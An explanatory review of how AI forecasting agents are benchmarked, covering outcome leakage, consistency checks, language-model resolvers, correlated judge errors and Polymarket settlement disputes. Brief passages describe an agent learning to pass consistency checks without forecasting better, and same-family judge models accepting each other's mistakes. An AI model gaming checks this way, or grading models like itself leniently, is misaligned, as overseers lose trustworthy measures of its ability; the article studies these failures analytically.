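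Nine fairly small, publicly downloadable models answered the questions with and without the archive. The archive improved the Brier scores of eight of them. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B went from 0.234 to 0.179. This result is useful because in earlier reports that searching helps forecasters, the agents might have found the answer. Even with the archive, three of the nine models scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time.

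The archive helped most with sports and awards questions and did the most harm on entertainment questions. Nearly all the entertainment questions were about whether a certain song would be number one on the American charts that week, and the answer was nearly always "no". Without the archive, the models mostly predicted "no". With it, they took fans' excited posts about the song as evidence for "yes". Llama-3.1-8B got more questions wrong with the archive than without it, but its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.230 because it was less confident when it was wrong.

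Ye and colleagues also designed the test to compare each forecast with the market price at the same moment, which would show whether the forecasts contained information that the price didn't. They report no results for this comparison.

The way Ye and colleagues chose questions also lets in some knowledge of the outcome. To find questions that Reddit had discussed, they had Qwen3-32B search the archive and rate how strongly the posts supported the correct answer, then kept only questions with strong evidence. This favours questions on which Reddit pointed to the correct answer, so the archive would probably help less on questions not selected this way. Qwen3-32B was also one of the nine models tested, and had the largest relative improvement. There may be a smaller leak in the archive itself, which leaves out posts with a voting score below five, because votes can arrive after the cutoff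 and a post that proved right may have collected more of them.

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes Bench to the Future 2, a set of 1,417 questions from October 2025 that an automated system wrote and later resolved. For each question, FutureSearch archived about 10,100 ordinary web pages, which agents search and read as if they were browsing the live web.

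The test included much stronger agents than Hindcast did. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.131, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.143, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.151 and xAI's Grok 4.20 Beta 0.165, though Grok answered only 1,300 of the questions because of technical failures. With so many questions, Opus's 0.012 lead over Gemini is statistically significant, but barely.

FutureSearch's own forecaster did best, scoring 0.119 against 0.130 for Opus on the 1,367 questions that both answered. Liptay and colleagues work for FutureSearch, which made the questions, stored the pages and used the benchmark to build the forecaster. They acknowledge that the forecaster may be overfitted to these questions. The company couldn't control the outcomes, but it could keep adjusting its system until the score improved. Testing the forecaster on new questions would show how much of its advantage remains.

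Stored pages also help reviewers distinguish what an agent overlooked from what nobody could have known. One question asked whether Brazil's lower house would pass a recycling and waste bill by the end of 2025. Opus gave this a 30% chance after making 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure, and none about COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host. The house passed the bill on 29 October, twelve days before the summit opened. Human experts reviewed 130 of the questions on which Opus did worst and found serious errors of judgment like this one in only 24.

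An archive can't remove what a model learned in training. When Liptay and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.7, which has a cutoff of January 2026, it appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025. The benchmark is therefore useless for Opus 4.7 and any later model, and FutureSearch has to keep making new ones. Hindcast has the same weakness, because its archive would not stop a newer model from using an outcome it learned in training. Its abstract claims to close the leak through training data too, but that holds only because all nine models are older than the questions.

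### Letting the news arrive day by day

Both of those tests ask for a forecast at a single moment, whereas *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) simulates the passage of time. It starts on 24 December 2025 with 330 open questions and about 7 million news articles. Whenever the agent chooses to move to the next day, the program adds that day's articles and reveals the answers to any questions that have resolved. The agent can revise its forecasts as often as it likes until the end of March 2026.

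Goel and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the *Pitfalls* paper, first tried a commercial search service with a date filter. In one run, on a simulated 30 January, the agent searched for favourites in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics. The service returned a fan wiki page dated 9 January that listed all three medallists, although the race took place on 8 February. The researchers then switched to stored copies of news articles and blocked all other web access. The program that ranks the articles finished training in mid-2025, so it can't favour topics that only became important in 2026.

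The questions ask for a short answer, such as a name, and the agent may spread its probability over up to five answers. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors. If an agent gives 55% to the team that wins the Super Bowl and 25% and 10% to two others, it scores

1 − (0.55 − 1)² − 0.25² − 0.10² = 0.725.

A confident correct answer scores 1, a confident wrong one scores −1, and no answer scores 0. GPT-5.5 did best, and its first choice was correct on about 25% of questions. The three models with downloadable weights scored below zero with their standard software, so they would have done better by not answering. Better memory tools and instructions raised their scores above zero.

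GPT-5.5 did not make full use of the news. When Goel and colleagues asked it each question afresh, one day before the answer became known, it got 31.2% right, compared with 24.8% when it had followed events and revised its forecasts. In another experiment, they started every agent with the weakest agent's forecasts. None raised its score to zero by the end, even though they received feedback that their scores were negative.

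FutureSim's questions come from Al Jazeera articles, so it still has the problem of questions written from news of what happened. Asking for a name avoids the lopsided yes-or-no answers of earlier datasets, but the question "Who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister?" still implies that someone was. One of the agents, DeepSeek V4 Pro, often put probability on answers such as "no new appointment" and lost points for it. That could have been reasonable in January 2026, but it is almost always wrong in a set of questions made from reports of appointments. An agent that works this out gains an advantage it wouldn't have in live forecasting.

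GPT-5.5 also helped select the questions, and it later answered them best. It is hard to say whether helping with the selection raised its score, because one of its tasks was to find questions whose answers were already clear before January, and Goel and colleagues then removed those questions.

### Scores before and after the training cutoff

A direct way to check whether a model has memorized outcomes is to compare its scores on events from before and after its cutoff. If it has, it should do much better on the earlier ones. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, with no search or other information. About half had resolved by the end of 2024, and the others on or after 30 June 2025.

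| Model | Cutoff of training data | Brier score, earlier questions | Brier score, later questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.220 | 0.189 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | October 2023 | 0.264 | 0.234 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | October 2023 | 0.231 | 0.210 |

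All six models did slightly better on the later questions, whereas remembering answers would have helped them more on the earlier ones. This doesn't rule out memory, however. Li and colleagues treat the later questions as new to every model, but only Opus 4.1 and the two Qwen models had cutoffs before 30 June 2025. At least 480 of the 1,152 later questions resolved before Sonnet 4.6's cutoff, so it could have seen those answers too.

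The later questions may also have been easier. The two Qwen models improved on them by an average of 0.026, and memory can't explain this because both groups of questions come after those models' cutoff. The four Claude models improved by 0.022. If the later questions were easier for the Claude models by the same 0.026, those models gained at most 0.004 from memory of earlier outcomes, which is well within the margin of error. However, two weak models are only a rough guide to what is easy for four strong ones.

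Li and colleagues suspect that the models have memorised the most prominent events. The Claude models did no worse on heavily traded markets than on lightly traded ones for earlier questions, but somewhat worse for later questions. However, the larger Qwen model shows the same shift, and it can't have memorised either group of questions. The comparison therefore gives little evidence that memorisation inflated these scores, but it only tests models that answer from the question alone. A model with search tools might recognise a clue it would not have recalled unaided.

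Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, another 2026 paper, cited by Li and colleagues, found that models given this instruction do not forecast like models that never had the knowledge.

### Checking forecasts against each other

Developers can also avoid the wait for outcomes by checking whether an agent's forecasts about related events are consistent with each other. Anyone can do this on the day the agent makes the forecasts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) develops ten kinds of check and provides a set of 3,000 checks for questions that resolve in 2028. A benchmark that relies on outcomes could not score forecasts on those questions before then.

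The simplest check compares an agent's probabilities for an event and its negation. Suppose an agent gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and a 50% chance that it won't. If it believes both numbers, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bill passes, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it fails. Someone who sells it both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens, for a sure profit of ten cents.

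In a real market, prices move as people trade. Paleka and colleagues therefore treat the agent as an automated market maker that adjusts its price with every trade, and calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. If *a* is the agent's probability for the event and *b* its probability for the negation, the profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This is zero when *a* and *b* add up to 1, and about 0.01 when they are 0.6 and 0.5. The paper counts any value of 0.01 or more as a failure. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from forecasting platforms.

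They then compared the inconsistency of up to 14 forecasters, built from eight 2024 models, with the forecasters' Brier scores. On questions from the platforms, the correlation across all ten checks was 0.62 when inconsistency was measured by profit and 0.85 when it was measured statistically, where 1 is a perfect correlation. On questions written from news articles, it was 0.49 and 0.66. The check with the highest correlation, 0.92 on platform questions, tested whether the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A equals the chance of both. The negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on platform questions but −0.36 on news questions, where the less consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

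Some of this correlation exists because better models are better at most things. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam for language models, also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions. The checks as a whole correlated more strongly, but the size of the difference is uncertain because there were so few forecasters, and several were versions of the same model. The difference may also change for the much stronger agents of 2026.

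More fundamentally, the checks only compare an agent's answers with one another. Suppose an event has a true chance of 10%. An agent that gives it 90% and its negation 10% passes the check because the two add up to 1, but its expected Brier score is 0.73. An agent that gives the event 10% and its negation 80% fails the check, even though its forecast for the event is exactly right and has an expected score of 0.09. An agent can pass seven of the ten checks by answering 50% to everything, which requires no knowledge of the world.

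An agent could therefore learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. Paleka and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions, then adjusts the answers until a trader could no longer profit from inconsistencies among them. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

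## Language models that decide how questions resolved

Someone has to find out what happened, because checking an agent's forecasts against one another can't replace checking them against events. ForecastBench looks up half its outcomes in public databases, but many questions have no such database. To learn whether an EU regulation appeared by the deadline, somebody has to find the right document and read it correctly. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) found that this takes a careful expert 13 minutes per question on average. At that rate, the 1,499 questions in their set would take about 325 hours.

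Language models decided how the questions resolved. They can't change what happened, but the score now depends on how they interpret the evidence.

### Questions written and resolved by agents

The system built by Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch also writes the questions. It started from 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies. An agent with web search proposed one to seven rough questions from each text, and another agent added exact criteria and dates, producing 14,073 drafts. Other agents then rated whether each draft would reward good judgment, whether its wording was unambiguous, and whether an agent would be able to resolve it. Keeping only drafts with the top rating on all three, and then removing duplicates, left 1,499 questions. One question was whether at least eight F-16 Block 70 aircraft would have arrived in Bulgaria by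 the end of 2025.

Agents researched the questions on the live web in late October 2025, and five models turned the research into probabilities. Gemini 3 Pro came out too late to do its own research, so it was given GPT-5's research and instructions with a false date. It still forecast best, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5.

Gemini 3 Pro, the most successful forecaster, also resolved most of the questions. In January 2026, three agents running it looked up every outcome, two of them with identical instructions. All three agreed on 1,368 questions, or 91% of the set, and those answers became final without a check by any other model. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 acted as tiebreaker on the other 131.

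### Where the 96% comes from

To check the system, FutureSearch hired an expert forecaster to resolve 100 randomly chosen questions. The expert annulled three because data was unavailable. A government shutdown had interrupted data collection for one, and the sources named in the other two didn't publish the required figures. Using a standard adjustment for small samples, Bosse and colleagues estimate the share of defective questions as (3 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 3.9%, and so claim that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous.

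They add that this rate is lower than that of Metaculus, which has annulled about 8% of its questions. But the sample is too small to establish that, since the 95% interval for their rate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%. Other experts whom FutureSearch hired to rate 149 of the questions judged 12 of them (8.1%) too ambiguous or flawed to be likely to resolve successfully, and another 25 trivial or uninteresting.

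Judged against the expert, the automated resolver made four mistakes in 100 questions. It recorded one YES that should have been NO and one NO that should have been YES, and it gave verdicts on two questions that the expert annulled. The same adjustment gives an error rate of 4.9%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* promotes the method as a source of benchmarks that "can never be saturated". Wrong verdicts do limit how well a forecaster can score. If two in every hundred were wrong, even a perfect forecaster would score 0.02 instead of 0, but today's forecasters score far worse than that.

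The mistakes follow a pattern. The Gemini agents tended to accept search snippets without checking them, and on their own they would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions. One question asked whether the US transport department would list any road safety grants on its website between mid-October and the end of December. The Gemini agent opened the current page, found a "last updated" date within that period, and gave its verdict. Opus 4.5 either looked for archived copies of the page or, with different instructions, concluded that it couldn't verify the answer.

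The agents also had trouble establishing that something had not happened. A search would certainly find a US attack on Greenland if there had been one, but it may miss names the government has added to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents wrongly resolved a question about whether the United States would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list.

### Voting and deliberation on settled markets

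In a Yale thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested whether several different models resolve questions better than one. Kota took 1,189 yes-or-no questions from 703 markets that the American exchange Kalshi had already settled, and used Kalshi's verdicts as the correct answers. For each question, Kota gave DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model the same search results, at most ten documents dated no later than the day after the market's resolution date. The OpenAI model is named as GPT-5 Nano in the text but GPT-4o in the tables.

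| Resolver | Same verdict as Kalshi |
|---|---|
| Always answers NO | 59.0% |
| Llama | 81.24% |
| OpenAI model | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek | 82.42% |
| Majority vote of the three | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after deliberation | 76.11% |

A majority vote of the three models was only half a percentage point more accurate than DeepSeek alone, because the models were often wrong on the same questions. If their errors had been unrelated, the vote would have been right about 91% of the time. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was wrong 77% of the time. Some of these shared errors must come from giving all three models the same documents, so models that search separately might share fewer.

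In the deliberation test, three models answered, read each other's reasoning, and answered again. Kota attributes the poor result to confident but mistaken models that persuaded correct ones to change their answers. The counts don't support this as the main cause, because the models changed their answers only 88 times, 45 times from right to wrong and 43 times from wrong to right, while deliberation got about 80 more questions wrong than the majority vote. Much of the gap existed before any model read another's reasoning. When all three gave the same first answer, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the voting test. The two tests used different prompts, which may be the reason. The result gives no reason to expect deliberation to help, but it doesn't show that deliberation itself lowers accuracy by seven points.

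Besides persuasion, Kota describes four kinds of error, each with an example:

- The search missed the evidence. Glen Powell did host Saturday Night Live in its 51st season, but the articles named only other hosts.
- The models misjudged the timing of the evidence. Asked whether the S&P 500 index had risen above 6,699.99 before 2026, they had only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and took the lack of actual prices to mean that it hadn't.
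- A model made up its own reading of the question. It was about whether the word "star" occurs in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album, and the model looked for a performer called Star.
- All three models interpreted good evidence in the same mistaken way. The articles implied that a budget bill would cut about $825 billion from Medicaid, above the $800 billion in the question, but the models answered NO because no article confirmed that the bill had become law.

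In all four examples the correct answer was YES and every model answered NO, mostly because it treated missing evidence as evidence that nothing had happened. Four selected examples can't show how common this mistake is, but it resembles the one about the sanctions list. It is a particular problem in a resolver, because a resolver that defaults to NO when evidence is missing will give credit to a forecaster that usually predicts NO.

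Kota's resolvers were much less accurate than FutureSearch's, but they used weaker models and a fixed set of documents, and nobody had screened the questions for ease of resolution. Accuracy also varied by topic, with the weighted vote right on 92.9% of sports questions and 58% of questions about companies. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that GPT-4o was 89.3% accurate on Polymarket questions, compared with 98.2% for the answers that people submit to UMA, the service that settles those questions. The 89.3% may be too high because, as Kota points out, the study behind it didn't exclude questions whose outcomes the model could have learned in training.

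Kota's majority vote was right on 88.3% of questions when the models were unanimous and on 57.8% when they were split, so it makes sense to send split votes to a human. But 114 of the vote's 203 errors were unanimous, and this rule would miss all of them. If the vote settled only the 563 questions on which the models were unanimous and their stated confidence was high, it would make only about 12 errors, but a human would have to settle the other 626.

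### When the resolver's errors favour the forecaster

A resolver's accuracy doesn't reveal how much its errors distort a forecaster's score. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 questions, and 80 of the events happen. It is overconfident, and its correct Brier score is

(80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.17.

Now let different resolvers decide what happened:

| What the resolver gets wrong | Events recorded as having happened | Brier score |
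|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 0.17 |
| 10 failures recorded as successes | 90 | 0.09 |
| 5 failures recorded as successes | 85 | 0.13 |
| 4 successes recorded as failures, and 1 failure as a success | 77 | about 0.19 |

A resolver built on the same model might misread ten of the failures, because whatever led the agent to predict these events also leads the resolver to conclude that they happened. The score would then almost halve, and calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur, would look perfect, because the agent said 90% and the record would show that 90% of the events happened. A resolver that errs on 5% of questions regardless of the forecast makes the agent look worse than it is. If the same number of errors all favour the agent, the score improves to 0.13. A resolver with 95% accuracy can therefore make the agent's score either better or worse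 than the true one.

The expert's sample of FutureSearch's questions included two wrong yes-or-no verdicts, too few to tell whether the errors favoured Gemini. If both had agreed with forecasts Gemini made with 90% confidence, they would have improved its average score by 0.016, slightly more than its lead over GPT-5. That is close to a worst case, because it assumes GPT-5 gained nothing from the same errors, and the two models forecast from the same research and were probably often wrong together. Gemini may well deserve first place, but using a resolver from another company would have been a better test of that.

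### Different companies, similar mistakes

How much another company's model would help depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the agent's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, with more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Pairs from the same company picked the same wrong answer more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

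Random picking is a weak baseline, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest and would attract independent thinkers too. An error in the answer key would also look like a shared mistake. But neither explanation removes the problem for anyone who uses a model as a grader. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Models less accurate than the grader got too many marks, especially those from the same company, because the grader accepted the mistakes it shared with them. More accurate models got too few, because the grader marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. A forecaster that becomes more accurate than the model resolving its questions could lose points in the same way.

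Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. It takes the agreement beyond what independent models of the same accuracy would show, as a share of the most there could be:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they agree completely. Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree about 81% of the time if they were independent. If they agree 90% of the time, they score about 0.46. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

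Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small model got only 41% right and Llama got 51%. The judges also favoured similar models from other companies, so the bias extends beyond models overrating their own text. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike.

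### How many votes a panel is worth

Several studies from 2026 convert shared errors into a number of effective votes. They measure the correlation ρ between two models' errors, which is 0 if an error by one reveals nothing about whether the other is wrong, and 1 if they always fail on the same items. A panel of n models with an average correlation of ρ is then worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have failed together on fewer than one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested a panel for labelling products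 in online shops. The last row of the table applies the formula to the correlations that Kota reports.

| Panel | Models or configurations | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
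| Kota: market resolvers | 3 | 0.60 | 1.4 |

Adding more judges soon stops helping when their errors are correlated. At Kohli's correlation of 0.39, even an infinitely large panel would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes. Errors are also correlated because some items are harder for every judge, but difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between Kohli's panel and an independent one. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, which may miss what makes an item hard for language models in particular.

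A panel with more effective votes isn't necessarily more accurate. The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were each right 91–93% of the time, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of six leading and five small models had 3.8 effective votes instead of 1.4, but its majority was right only 91.5% of the time because the weaker models could outvote the better ones. Results also differ on whether panels help at all. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, while the one in *SynthAVE* beat every individual judge.

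Apart from Kota's, these panels judged sentences, responses and product labels, so their correlations may not hold for judging events. Still, the results suggest that agreement between three copies of Gemini is weak confirmation. Using a second company's model would be an improvement, but someone would still have to check a sample by hand to learn which mistakes the two models share. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking such a sample before relying on a panel, and using it to choose the voting rule.

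### Questions that drop out of the record

An operator can also flatter a forecaster without recording a single false outcome. Take the agent that says 0.9 on 100 questions, 80 of which come true. If the operator discards ten of the 20 failures as "ambiguous", the score falls from 0.17 to

(80 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81) / 90 ≈ 0.099.

That is almost as good as the 0.09 from recording those ten failures as successes. The operator needn't intend to cheat. People tend to reread a question's wording after a wrong prediction but rarely look for ambiguity after a right one, and most questions contain some if you look hard enough.

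FutureSearch's system rejected 89% of its draft questions before the outcomes existed, so it couldn't select the ones on which a forecast had turned out well. Once the outcomes are known, someone who has no stake in the score and hasn't seen the forecasts should decide which questions to discard. Publishing the discarded questions with their forecasts would also let readers recalculate the score with them included.

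A resolver that never discards a question isn't safe either, because it has to guess when no source published the necessary figure. If it is built on the forecaster's model, it may well guess what the forecaster predicted.

World Monitor is a website that publishes AI forecasts about geopolitics and economics. In July 2026 its founder reported in *We Grade Our Own Forecasts* (Habib, 2026) that the site had voided 92 of its 124 resolved forecasts, or 74%, because their criteria were too vague. The remaining 32 had a Brier score of 0.202. Habib deserves credit for publishing the number of voids, but the score for those 32 doesn't show how the other 92 would have scored.

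In October, Habib withdrew the figures after an audit. The scoring program had recorded some outcomes without reading the data that determined them and had counted some forecasts more than once. It had also scored some forecasts using a later probability instead of the one first published, despite a promise in the July article that the original probabilities would stay fixed "forever".

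## Polymarket: when the settling source is disputed or tampered with

Contests for AI forecasters take many of their questions from Polymarket and usually accept its verdicts. Those verdicts also determine which traders get paid, so traders have a strong motive to look for weaknesses in how Polymarket reaches them. In 2026, traders disputed the wording of questions and who should interpret it, and someone appears to have tampered with a thermometer used to settle bets.

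### From a proposed outcome to a token vote

Each Polymarket question has rules that name a resolution source and an end date. Once the outcome seems clear, anyone can propose it by posting a bond, typically $750. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to challenge the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the proposal becomes final, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A challenge leads to a second proposal, and if someone challenges that too, the question goes to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA. The token holders debate for a day or two on the chat service Discord and then vote for about 48 hours.

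Under the rules in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, voters lock up ("stake") their tokens and have influence in proportion to their stake. They first submit a hashed vote, much as agents in *Foresight Arena* submit hashed forecasts, and reveal it in the next 24 hours, so nobody can copy a vote while voting is open. When the system launched in 2023, voters lost 0.1% of their stake for each wrong or missing vote, and those who had voted correctly shared those tokens.

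Voters are "wrong" if their answers differ from the final result, because the vote decides the answer. OpenZeppelin (2022), an auditor, describes the penalty as moving stake from minority and absent voters to the majority.

Suppose a voter with 10,000 staked tokens is 90% sure that the correct answer is YES, but thinks there is a 70% chance that the majority will say NO. A vote against the majority loses ten tokens, so the expected loss is seven tokens for voting YES and three for voting NO, before counting the majority's reward. Both figures come from the voter's estimate of how the majority will vote, and the 90% confidence in YES doesn't affect them.

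UMA relies on a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. The truth is usually the easiest answer to coordinate on. If the question is who won an election, a voter who wants to match strangers does best by naming the winner. But when the wording is ambiguous, voters may predict the majority better from the opinions of a few large holders than from a careful reading of the rules. Hiding the votes doesn't prevent this, because voters have already argued in public for a day or more.

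Agreement matters even more if the first vote fails. Under the launch rules, a question moved to another round unless at least 65% of all staked tokens backed the same answer. Before that round, everyone could see how the others had voted.

### Voters who have placed bets

The voters may also have money on the question. In May 2026, The Wall Street Journal compared Polymarket accounts with public records of UMA votes and directly linked at least 60% of the past year's active voters to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the bet they were voting on. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half the votes.

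The one-in-five figure doesn't show that conflicted voters changed any result, because a dispute counts even if the only voter with a bet held very few tokens. The true share of disputes with a conflicted voter may be higher, since most voters are anonymous and can trade through accounts that nobody has linked to them.

The penalty for voting with the minority is too small to deter someone with a large bet. A voter with $50,000 in staked tokens risks $50 by backing the less popular answer. If that answer would win them $20,000 on Polymarket, they profit on average as long as their vote raises the chance of that result by more than about 0.25 percentage points. The penalty can therefore push voters with no bet towards the expected majority while having little effect on those with the most to gain.

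A spokeswoman for Polymarket told the Journal that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote, and that UMA spreads authority across the market instead of giving it to a single decision maker. James Fry, a spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. He blamed the complaints on a small number of traders who had lost money.

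The 0.2% is a share of contracts, and some disputed contracts are very large. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran met a requirement for a "permanent" end to hostilities. Nine token holders controlled half the voting power. UMA argued in an older explanation that the system is secure as long as buying 51% of the tokens costs more than a corrupt verdict would earn, but this is less reassuring when a few holders already have most of the votes they would need.

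Fry is right that losing traders have a motive to complain, and some of their complaints may be weak. Garrick Wilhelm bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not agree to a cease-fire. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government, and 87% of the voting tokens backed the view that this covered Hezbollah. Wilhelm thought the rules excluded this truce. Voters had a financial reason to agree with one another, so the size of the majority doesn't show who read the rules correctly. Wilhelm's loss doesn't show that anyone cheated, either.

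One voter, who uses the name Scout, openly defends the conflict of interest. In April, a group that pools UMA votes removed him from its voting committee over allegations of past market manipulation. Scout denied manipulating markets but told the Journal that he routinely bet on disputed contracts while voting on them. He argued that voters without a bet spend "five minutes max" on research, while traders have a reason to investigate properly.

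A bet does give a voter a reason to learn the facts, but it also gives them a reason to argue for the side they bought. A trader who discovers after betting that their bet should lose has no financial reason to vote against it.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

Polymarket settled its daily bets on the highest temperature in Paris using one sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, run by the national weather service, Météo-France. Euronews (2026) reports that the sensor is near the airport perimeter. Because these bets left almost nothing to interpret, the sensor was a tempting target for tampering.

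At about 7 p.m. on 6 April 2026, the temperature reading jumped about 4°C in 12 minutes to 22.5°C, then returned to normal, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026). The afternoon had averaged 18°C. A Polymarket user won about $14,000.

It happened again on 15 April. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that the temperature reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and started to fall, then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while humidity dropped sharply. One trader had bet that 18°C would not be the day's highest temperature. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that the trader staked $119 and made a profit of $21,398. A share that paid $1 if the bet won therefore cost about half a cent, which implied a chance of more than 99% that 18°C would remain the day's high.

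Accounts of this bet differ. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* describes it as a winning bet on 22°C. The firm Bubblemaps found that a trader had bought "NO" shares shortly before the spike and made 180 times the stake, which fits the bet against 18°C better.

Outsiders noticed the spikes before Polymarket said anything. Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, reported both to Météo-France. One of its administrators, quoted by Newswav, said they had first suspected sensor drift or a maintenance problem. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist, also reported the data. His company certifies insurance policies that pay out automatically under set weather conditions at the airport, so he was already watching the station closely. Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the April 15 spike.

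Météo-France examined the data, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data system. In a statement to DL News, it cited "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as the sensor data. This evidence makes a natural cause unlikely, but it doesn't show who was responsible or how they did it. The popular theory that someone used a battery-powered hair dryer came from online forums.

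On 19 April, Polymarket switched its Paris questions to a sensor at Le Bourget airport. It made no public announcement and did not reverse the payouts, according to Ta Nea. In July, Open's *Stangata su Polymarket, anche la Francia blocca la piattaforma di scommesse* (2026) reported that Paris prosecutors were still investigating suspected tampering. It listed the case among the reasons the French gambling regulator had ordered internet providers to block Polymarket that month.

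An AI agent that forecast the weather well could have scored badly here. If it had given 18°C a 99% chance on the evening of 15 April, a contest that copied Polymarket's verdict would have given it a Brier score of (0.99 − 0)² ≈ 0.98, almost the worst possible.

### A sale nobody knew about

In May and June 2026, Polymarket traders were betting on whether Strategy, an American company known for its large bitcoin holdings, would sell bitcoin by a deadline. The company sold some before the deadline but disclosed the sale only afterwards. The resulting dispute involved no suspicion that anyone had tampered with the settling source.

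The answer is yes if the question is whether the company sold in time, with the late disclosure as evidence, but no if the question is whether the public had confirmation of a sale by the deadline. Both questions are reasonable, but they need different forecasts. Suppose two agents believe there is a 70% chance of a sale in time and, if there is one, a 40% chance that the company will disclose it before the deadline. An agent that reads the question as being about the sale answers 0.7, while one that reads it as being about disclosure answers 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.

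| Agent's answer | Brier score if the sale counts | Brier score if only timely disclosure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.08 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that either of two agents with identical beliefs about the company can score far better than the other, depending on how the resolver reads the rules. Such a score mostly measures whether the agent guessed that reading correctly.

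The gap between the event and its disclosure also allows leakage. People inside a company know about a sale before the public does, and an agent with access to their messages could give a perfect "forecast" of something that had already happened. Rules that wait for late evidence lengthen this period, while rules that require timely disclosure can lead to the wrong answer about the event.

### When the forecaster can move the outcome

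The Paris trader's bet can be described as an excellent forecast even if it came true because the trader or an associate heated the sensor. The Brier score has the same weakness, since it would also reward a forecast that came true through tampering.

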